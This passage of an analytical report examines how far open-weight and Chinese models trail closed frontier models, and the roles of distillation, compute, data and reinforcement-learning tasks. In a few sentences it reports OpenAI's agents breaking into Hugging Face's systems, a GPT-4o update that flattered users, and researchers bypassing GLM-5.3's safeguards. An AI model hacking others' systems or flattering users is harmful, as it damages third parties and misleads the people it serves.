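Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. Kimi K3 shows this well, because different people measured the same model in several ways:

| Measure and method | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
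| Same index, fitted trends | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, from release of weights | 3.1 months |
| ECI, nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, fitted trends | 6.1 months |

By scaling01's count, tests of tool use and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was strong at both. It came first in a ranking of web-page design, ahead of every closed model. But in mathematics it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

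The difference between public and private benchmarks casts more doubt on the short estimates. Followers can see what a public test contains and train for similar tasks, even without copying the answers. 4o4-ai quotes Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, as saying that closed models "tend to be more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores. If so, a lag of three or four months on a public index understates how long an open model takes to become equally useful.

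Epoch AI's average lag of four months also looks short beside the average gap in scores it found, which was 8 ECI points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. New closed models often score well above the previous record. Depending on the method, a follower that scores between the old record and the new one counts either as matching only the old record or as being close in time to a model that is actually stronger. This may be why the average lag is only four months when the gap in scores is so large.

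Being open does not explain the whole lag of American open-weight models. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, although Amazon can spend far more than Moonshot.

### Is the lag growing?

The evidence is mixed on whether leads are getting longer or shorter. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lead rose from three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four months in 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6 to 10 months in 2025 to 4 to 7 months in July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither could complete the hardest.

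Some analysts have extended trend lines into the future. In Mozilla's trend lines, open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. If these rates held, open models would make as much progress in one month as closed models make in 5.5/3.9, or 1.41, months. The lag would shrink by 0.41 months each month, so a lag of 4.4 months would disappear in about 11 months.

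But this result depends heavily on which models are included in the fit. With METR's 89-day doubling time for closed models since 2024 and Mozilla's rate for open ones, the lag would grow by about three months a year. Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction", and it is too sensitive to the choice of models to show whether open models are catching up.

Extending past trends is a risky way to forecast the lag. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a line through past lags on the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on about that date. On the day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index. Forecasts can also depend on the index used. scaling01's trends for the Intelligence Index project that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027, but the same method applied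 to the ECI projects that they will never catch up.

A single release can also change the gap. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb measured a record lag of almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and Raschka puts its lag at 130 days. We can say with confidence only that open models have usually stayed between a few months and most of a year behind, and have not yet caught up in all areas.

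### Turnover among the closed developers

The leading closed developers also overtake one another. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026) reports that first place on LMArena changed hands 21 times in 39 months. LMArena is a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. The average stay in first place was less than two months, and the longest, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was five months.

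According to the article, which cites Stanford's AI Index, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. On LMArena's scale, a 25-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated model about 54% of the time, so a modest improvement is enough to take first place. Some changes in first place may also have been a company replacing its own model. The ranking is therefore better evidence that leads are narrow than that companies keep making large leaps past each other.

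The ECI shows larger changes over longer periods. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 145 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. By November 2026 Anthropic was in front, and Epoch AI had given its Fable 5.2 a record score of 174.

Google fell behind and later regained ground. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro was at the frontier in February 2026, but by July, scaling01 judged that Google had dropped behind Chinese developers on the Intelligence Index. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI, level with Fable 5.1. Epoch AI described this as the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place at the time.

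Meta also recovered some ground after the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025. It released Muse Spark in April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 155. That was within about a point of GPT-5.4, released the previous month, and four points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, released two weeks later.

First place among closed developers has rarely been secure for more than a few months. Joining the leading group has been much harder than changing places within it. The companies that recovered after falling behind all had very large budgets.

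### How followers catch up

A follower has the advantage of knowing that something works. After OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, several other developers built their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one did. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, although public information was limited.

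Methods spread through papers, conversations and people who change jobs. These routes help the leaders too, since they can read DeepSeek's papers and hire from smaller companies. A follower who understood a new method on the day it came out might still need three months for a large training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Developers also try to limit what rivals learn. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers".

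Waiting also makes training cheaper. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a follower who starts four months later needs about 30% less. That saving is too small to make up for a large difference in budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If compute needs halve every eight months, a follower would have to wait more than two years to make up for a tenfold difference.

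Followers have come close to the leaders with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8×10^24 FLOP, and that GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took about 11 times as much (6.6×10^25 FLOP). Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and GPT-5 scored 150. Methods improving at their usual rate would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.6 over those months. Moonshot's own innovations, methods copied from others, distillation and training aimed at benchmarks could all explain some of the rest. So could an error in the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

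### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about followers who distill a rival's model against the rival's wishes.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and later made the same accusation specifically about Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to 心怡, Moonshot had denied it the day before, saying that K3's gains came from its own architecture, which it had described in a public technical report. Google has also complained, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it reasons.

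Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because the evidence is in the companies' private records. Fast progress by a follower does not prove distillation. scaling01 notes that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since about autumn 2025. But scaling01 also lists explanations other than distillation, including that catching up is easier than leading and that the index tests skills developers can readily train for.

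How much it helps is a separate question. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy. The clearest example comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen family:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
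|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly as high as R1 in mathematics but almost a third lower in science. Distillation seems to transfer a narrow skill better than broad knowledge. A follower that relies on distillation may therefore look closer to the leader on a mathematics benchmark than in general use.

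Distillation is also limited as a way of competing for the lead, because it mostly helps a follower approach the model it learns from. Surpassing that model takes the follower's own research. Followers still need large-scale reinforcement learning to build models that reason well on many kinds of task. A leader can also prevent others from distilling its best model by not releasing it.

### Models that the public cannot use

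Public comparisons leave out unreleased models, which can make a lead look shorter than it is. On the AECI, Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, while its best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3. At the rate of improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, that 6.9-point difference equals about four months of progress.

In September, Anthropic had a model that scored 181.8 and was stronger than the one it released on 9 November. Comparing a follower only with released models would have missed that lead. 机器之心 adds that Anthropic's staff already use the November model, so it can help with research before any customer sees it.

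OpenAI is in a similar position. Its unreleased November model has a lower pretraining loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the company has not published a comparable capability score. Unreleased models are therefore better evidence of how far these companies are ahead of the public than of which of the two leads. Followers have unreleased models too, so measuring the true gap would require comparing the best internal models on both sides, and nobody has published such a comparison.

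A follower's lag behind Claude Mythos Preview could differ by three and a half months depending on whether it is measured from when Anthropic's employees got access or from when the public got a comparable model. Employees had a version from 24 February 2026, though it may not have been the final one. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public, with an ECI score about the same as scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview.

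### Restricted release

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that the company wanted to give trusted defenders a head start before attackers had anything similar. Its programme, Project Glasswing, helped the defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

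The head start lasted about five months. By September, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks on its own. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have reached similar conclusions about what the model can do. Epoch AI found in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could attack six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

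Restricting a model can delay a rival and protect the public for a while, but it costs the developer sales and doesn't prevent the capability from spreading. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot withdraw them or stop users from removing the safeguards, so defenders have to use the delay to prepare.

### The dispute in Washington

In July 2026 the short lags became a political issue. 心怡 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers in Washington about the risks of Chinese open-weight models, while nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to block the models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter defending open weights. The letter described distillation as a common and legitimate technique. Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta and IBM. OpenAI signed within a day and Google the day after, and within three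 days the letter had 77 signatories.

Commercial interests largely explain which companies took which side. Companies that sell access to closed models lose customers when a free alternative becomes good enough. Nvidia and the cloud companies sell the computing power needed to run any model, so they gain when models are cheap and widely used. However, OpenAI signed even though it sells access to closed models.

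Both camps also made arguments about safety. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Safety restrictions prevented American commercial models from helping to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who called that overstated because attackers can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

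People also disagreed about how much time the United States had. Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Moonshot released Kimi K3 only ten weeks later, with scores close to those of the best American models. The published results for K3 did not cover hacking, so they do not refute Amodei's estimate. Barry's later estimate of six to seven months is at the bottom of Amodei's range, and AISI's estimate of four to seven months is mostly below it.

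Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban and decided against it. A ban could have protected American companies' sales at home, but Moonshot and Z.ai would still have had their models, their methods and customers elsewhere. It would have done little to prolong the leaders' technical advantage unless it also limited what the Chinese developers could learn or how much compute they could use.

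## Does compute give a lasting advantage?

Chinese developers have come within months of the leaders while spending far less on compute. If they can keep doing so, compute gives little lasting advantage. Judging this requires knowing what a quoted "training cost" includes.

### What a training run costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated costs for 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive of its time. They charged each final run for the value its hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. On this measure, the cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). GPT-4 was the most expensive, at $40 million, but other ways of counting give much larger figures for the same model:

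| What the figure counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run: hardware's lost value and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run, at cloud rental prices | about $80 million |
| Hardware's lost value over the whole development | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

The rental figure is approximate because it relies on the study's finding that rental prices give costs about twice as high on average. It also excludes salaries. For the four models the researchers examined most closely, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost, and electricity 2% to 6%.

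Cottier and colleagues assumed that experiments, failed attempts and later training brought a model's total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. The ratio now seems to be much higher. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which implies a ratio of about ten, although their total also covers basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

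Synthetic data helps explain why. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer keeps only one in five generated tokens, and the model generating them is as large as the one being trained, each token kept takes about ten operations per parameter to generate and six to train on.

If the 2.4-fold annual growth continued, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. xAI may have reached that cost early with Grok 4, which used 5×10^26 FLOP. At the prices Denain and Wu used, renting that much compute in 2025 would have cost between $850 million and $1.7 billion. Even half the lower figure, $425 million, is above the trend, which gives about $310 million for July 2025.

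### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported a training cost for its model V3 that 心怡 puts at about $5.57 million, less than a tenth of outside estimates for GPT-4. According to its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of processor time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. About 96% of those hours went to pretraining, and the rest to teaching the model to handle longer texts and to a brief final stage of training.

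DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million figure for V3 left out its earlier research and its experiments on designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into the reasoning model R1. If final runs were the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, the research behind V3 would have cost about $56 million. Benedict Evans estimated DeepSeek's costs at $1.6 billion, which cannot cover the same things as the $5.6 million.

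The final run was cheap, but roughly as cheap as one should have expected. The eight-month halving time for compute comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They added terms to the loss formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla work that let each parameter and each token become more useful every year, then fitted the new formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

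Hardware also gets cheaper. Cottier and colleagues assume that the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 28% a year. Together, the two trends give the cost of matching an old model after t months:

cost = original cost × 2^(−t/8) × 0.72^(t/12)

DeepSeek's V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. In that time, better methods should have cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 by a factor of 6.2, and cheaper hardware should have cut the price of compute by a factor of 1.8. Together, these would reduce GPT-4's $80 million rental cost to about $7.4 million. DeepSeek spent somewhat less than that on a stronger model, which is impressive but does not require a secret breakthrough.

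The same trends help the leader, which can apply the new methods with a much larger budget, so taking the lead remains expensive even as old models become cheap to match.

### Frontier models for under 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

A run of that size costs at most $340 million at Denain and Wu's prices. That is less than 2% of the $18.8 billion that Sacra estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. It is also much less than Dario Amodei forecast in April 2024, when he said frontier developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

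Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute, guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed to January will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. At the same prices, that run would cost $2.6 billion to $5.1 billion.

机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If he is right, a developer with more processors can test more ideas and will find better methods as a result.

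### Do better methods help everyone equally?

A new method is worth less to a small developer if it only works well in large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by trying to account for the gain Ho and colleagues found, which adds up to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers began with a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components each reduced the compute needed by less than half. All the improvements together, including the invention of the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with published estimates for other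 improvements, such as better data, the total gain at small scale stayed under 100 times.

The researchers then trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

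Extending these lines to a 2023 training budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP gave the following gains:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two gains depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. So the same decade of research made large training runs thousands of times more efficient, but made small ones less than 100 times more efficient.

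These are long extrapolations. By Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer in the experiments needed only about 10^17 FLOP, while the estimate for 2023 is for training runs about 100,000 times larger. A small error in the slope of either line would change the 352 greatly. But when the researchers varied the difference between the slopes by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

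*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two ways of modelling the gains from better algorithms. The usual model multiplies the quality of a developer's algorithms by its compute, so a 10% improvement in algorithms gives every developer the same 10% gain. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only until a developer lacks the compute to use them. A developer with little compute could then read every paper and still gain nothing from the latest ones.

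Over short periods, reality is probably nearer the usual model. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 in 2026. With its old methods, it would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient at that scale. At the 2025 scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. A follower whose compute had not grown would therefore still get most of the gain. Davidson guesses that the real difference is similarly small, because companies probably measure progress over months, not decades.

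Scale may matter more for discovering methods than for copying them. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25 FLOP. At Denain and Wu's prices, the small test costs a few hundred dollars and the large one costs $17 million to $34 million. A researcher who could afford only the small test might well discard the idea. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that important innovations may look modest at small scale. This would explain why Anthropic can train some frontier models cheaply and still need enormous amounts of compute.

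### Compute against a developer's own methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of the difference between models comes from compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and used their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. For a model with score y and training compute C, they fitted:

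ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

The period term covers methods the whole industry adopted, and the developer term covers whatever one company does consistently better than others. The rest is specific to the model. According to this formula, ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the developer about 14%. Nearly half was specific to the individual model. But at the frontier, compute mattered far more. The best model early in the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% after a correction for guessing, and the best at the end was GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. This table divides the improvement, measured in log-odds (the left side of the formula), among its sources:

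| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times more compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total, before rounding the parts | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of frontier performance, and that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without more compute than its rivals.

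That share may be too high. For GPT-4.5, the study used an outside estimate of about 4×10^27 FLOP, eight times the largest run that Epoch AI knows of. If GPT-4.5 took 5×10^26 FLOP, compute would contribute about 2.2 instead of 2.9, but would still be the largest contributor. The researchers got broadly similar results when they left out all models with compute estimates from the same outside source.

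More importantly, the study excludes reasoning models, so it misses the period when OpenAI and Anthropic made large gains with hardly any change in pretraining loss. Kaplan's view that algorithms have driven most recent progress may be right for 2025 and 2026 even if compute dominated before then. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of current progress, but this is one person's judgement. Some of that share also depends on compute, because better algorithms come partly from experiments.

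Below the frontier, methods made a much bigger difference. The compute that a major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period. Some developers of small models were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even within a single company, models near the top of the range used compute about 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. These gains help followers who want to sell a cheap, adequate model, but don't give them the best one.

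### Who has the computing power?

Of the five developers with the most compute, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) largely run their own data centres. Google also designs its own processors, which Cottier and colleagues say cost it less than buying other companies' chips. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly rent from cloud companies, including some that compete with them.

| Developer | Terms | Scale |
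|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly rents | About $50 billion committed for 2026 |
| Anthropic | Mostly rents | $18.8 billion spent in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Google | Mostly owns | Up to $205 billion of capital spending by its parent in 2026 |
| Meta | Mostly owns | Up to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Mostly owns | Ran the largest known training run |
| MiniMax and Z.ai together | Chinese developers | Less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 |

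The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years and also serves the companies' other businesses.

Anthropic's filings for its public offering give the clearest view of a developer's contracts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion in October. An amended filing on 10 November reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, almost three times Anthropic's recent annual rate of compute spending. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. It also plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567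 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Contracts like these can keep rivals out. Because memory and power equipment are scarce, a newcomer with plenty of money may still have to wait years for the kind of capacity Anthropic has already reserved. Compute is therefore unlike an ordinary commodity, which anyone can buy immediately at the market price.

But they also carry a large risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay its suppliers while its customers can leave at any time. The company had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and then raised $81 billion from its offering. The total would cover the next year's obligations three times over, but less than half of what it expects to incur by the end of 2030, so the rest has to come from revenue or new investors.

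Hardware also loses value quickly. If the price of computing keeps falling by 28% a year, a rival who waits three years can buy the same capacity for about 38% of the original price. A developer that wants to stay ahead in compute has to keep buying it.

### What export controls change

American export controls are meant to stop Chinese developers from catching up by buying chips. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of Nvidia's best AI processors to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the United States barred the H800 too, and it has both tightened and loosened the rules since. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

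Controls are unlikely to prevent an individual training run of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, which would take about 27 days on 10,000 H100-class processors, a small cluster by American standards. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a developer with methods as good as Anthropic's could reach the frontier with a model not many times larger than this.

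A shortage of chips limits the work around a training run more than the run itself. A developer with a tenth of the processors can test far fewer ideas at a useful scale, generate less synthetic data and serve fewer customers. According to 心怡, DeepSeek began charging double for its flagship model at peak hours in July 2026. A shortage of processors might well explain that, but so might higher demand than the company expected.

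It is hard to say how much of the Chinese lag comes from export controls. MiniMax and Z.ai also have far less money than Anthropic, and would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Amazon faces no such controls and still trails Moonshot in open-weight models.

### Developers that had the compute and fell behind

Like Amazon, Meta and Google trailed poorer companies for a time despite ample compute, but xAI's experience is more striking. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, took about an eighth of the compute. Yet METR's original measurements gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and Grok 4 one of 1 hour 50 minutes. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so GPT-5 may not really have been better, but xAI gained little from the extra compute. One reason may be Grok 4's heavy use of reinforcement learning, which Toby Ord's analysis suggests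 needs a lot of compute to improve a model.

A developer can get ahead of a rival that has spent more on compute. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, while Epoch AI's figures imply roughly $17 billion for OpenAI. By November 2026, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Better methods or better choices were evidently enough to overcome a 2.5-fold difference in spending.

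No developer has yet taken the overall lead from rivals with far more compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot have come close, but neither has had the best general model. Google and Meta also had enough compute to train new models after a disappointing one, which a smaller company may not be able to do.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues implies that the Chinese start-up 01.AI used compute about 23 times as efficiently as small developers did. This estimate is higher than the ones for OpenAI and Anthropic, though those two are very uncertain. Even so, 01.AI gave up pretraining very large models in January 2025, and its team joined Alibaba's cloud business.

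## Do data, talent and secret methods give a lasting advantage?

Anthropic may have overtaken OpenAI with less compute because it had better training data, better researchers or methods its rivals did not know. But competitors can buy data, hire researchers and work out the methods themselves.

### Licensed text

Developers collected most of their pretraining text from the public web without paying for it. As publishers began to sue or block them, some developers bought licences. Reuters reported the terms of Google's deal with Reddit, and The Wall Street Journal reported those of the other two:

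| Agreement | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Google and Reddit, February 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| OpenAI and News Corp, May 2024 | Possibly over $250 million in five years, partly as credits for OpenAI's products |
| Amazon and The New York Times, May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

These are small sums for such companies. For example, $60 million is less than three hours of the capital spending Google's parent plans for 2026.

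A data licence keeps rivals out only if the owner promises not to sell to them, and owners earn more by selling the same archive several times. For example, Reddit signed an agreement with Google and, three months later, one with OpenAI. Reddit told investors that its first data licences, worth $203 million in total, ran for two to three years.

There is some evidence that training on copyrighted text helps. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa et al., 2024) compared Norwegian models trained with and without it. Newspapers and non-fiction books improved the results, while fiction may have made them worse. These models were far smaller than frontier models, which are already trained on much more text.

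The largest known payment was a settlement in September 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Three months earlier, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought, but not keep a pirated library. Under that ruling, a rival could get the same text by buying and scanning the books. If that cost $20 a book (an invented figure), the total would be $10 million. If higher courts decide that training requires a licence, text will cost every developer more, which would hurt small ones most.

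### Records of what users do

A developer with many users can see what people ask for and where its models fail. It can train on users' ratings of answers, or on whether programmers keep the code its models suggest. Staff can also turn common failures into new training tasks.

In September 2025, for example, the company behind the coding tool Cursor said it was retraining its autocomplete model several times a day on whether users accepted its suggestions. A new version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A rival without such a product could not have collected the same data.

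But users' approval is an imperfect guide to quality. In April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o. The model began to flatter people and agree with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Some people expect a feedback loop in which more users make a better model, which then attracts more users. Even if both steps work, the loop may soon fade. Suppose that 1% more users improve the model by a%, and that a 1% better model attracts b% more users. An initial gain in users then grows to:

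total gain = initial gain / (1 − a × b)

If a = 0.1 and b = 2, which are made-up values, a 10% gain in users grows to 12.5% and stops there. The leader's advantage would keep growing only if a × b were 1 or more.

There are statistical reasons to think that a is small for a company that already has many users. If a developer wants to know what share p of people prefer one style of answer, and n people rate it, the typical error is:

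√(p(1 − p)/n)

When opinion is evenly split, an estimate based on 10,000 user ratings has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and a million ratings reduce it to 0.05. For common questions, that extra precision is of little use. Extra users help more with rare requests, which a smaller company might never see.

The ranking of the leading developers doesn't suggest a strong loop either. Anthropic took the lead even though ChatGPT was far more popular with consumers than Claude. However, many of Anthropic's customers are programmers, and their work may be more useful for training than casual chats. Anthropic evidently thinks such data is useful, because in August 2025 it began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats and coding sessions. But by default, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on data from business customers.

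A developer that lacks users can also buy records of user behaviour. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. A friend at DeepSeek advised the founder of a profitable app to stop making products and sell his data. In the United States, the data supplier Mercor has been seeking to buy code, emails, chat logs and recorded meetings from failed or acquired start-ups. Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports offers of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

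### Tasks built for reinforcement learning

Developers also commission tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task includes a problem, a simulated workspace called an environment (such as a copy of an office program) and a way to score the result. These tasks are more directly linked to better models than licensed text is. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, attributed the major capability gains of late 2025 to more compute for reinforcement learning, and extra compute helps little without enough tasks.

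Estimates of spending differ enormously. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates what Anthropic paid outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report in The Information about Anthropic's plans. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, gives Mercor's revenue from a leaked financial document. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate for China. 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, reports a SemiAnalysis estimate for the leading developers combined.

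| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on two kinds of environment, 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Spending on environments that Anthropic discussed for the year from September 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| Mercor's sales to model developers, first half of 2026 | About $560 million |
| Spending by the six largest Chinese developers with American data-labelling firms | About $500 million a year |
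| Leading developers' data budgets, 2026 | Over $10 billion |

Much of the difference comes from what each figure includes. Mercor's sales also cover experts who grade models' answers, and the last figure covers data in general. Wing VC expected spending on environments to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even with that growth, Anthropic's purchases of those two kinds would be well below $1 billion.

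According to 许, a good software-engineering task can cost more than $10,000, so $1 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 at that price. A small developer could not afford many, but the large ones can all buy from the same suppliers. One supplier, Mercor, sells to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to newer companies such as Reflection AI. Huxiu reports that some buyers now pay for exclusive rights, which would slow the spread of particular tasks, but rivals could still order similar ones.

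Tasks also wear out as models master them, so last year's collection may be of little use for training this year's model.

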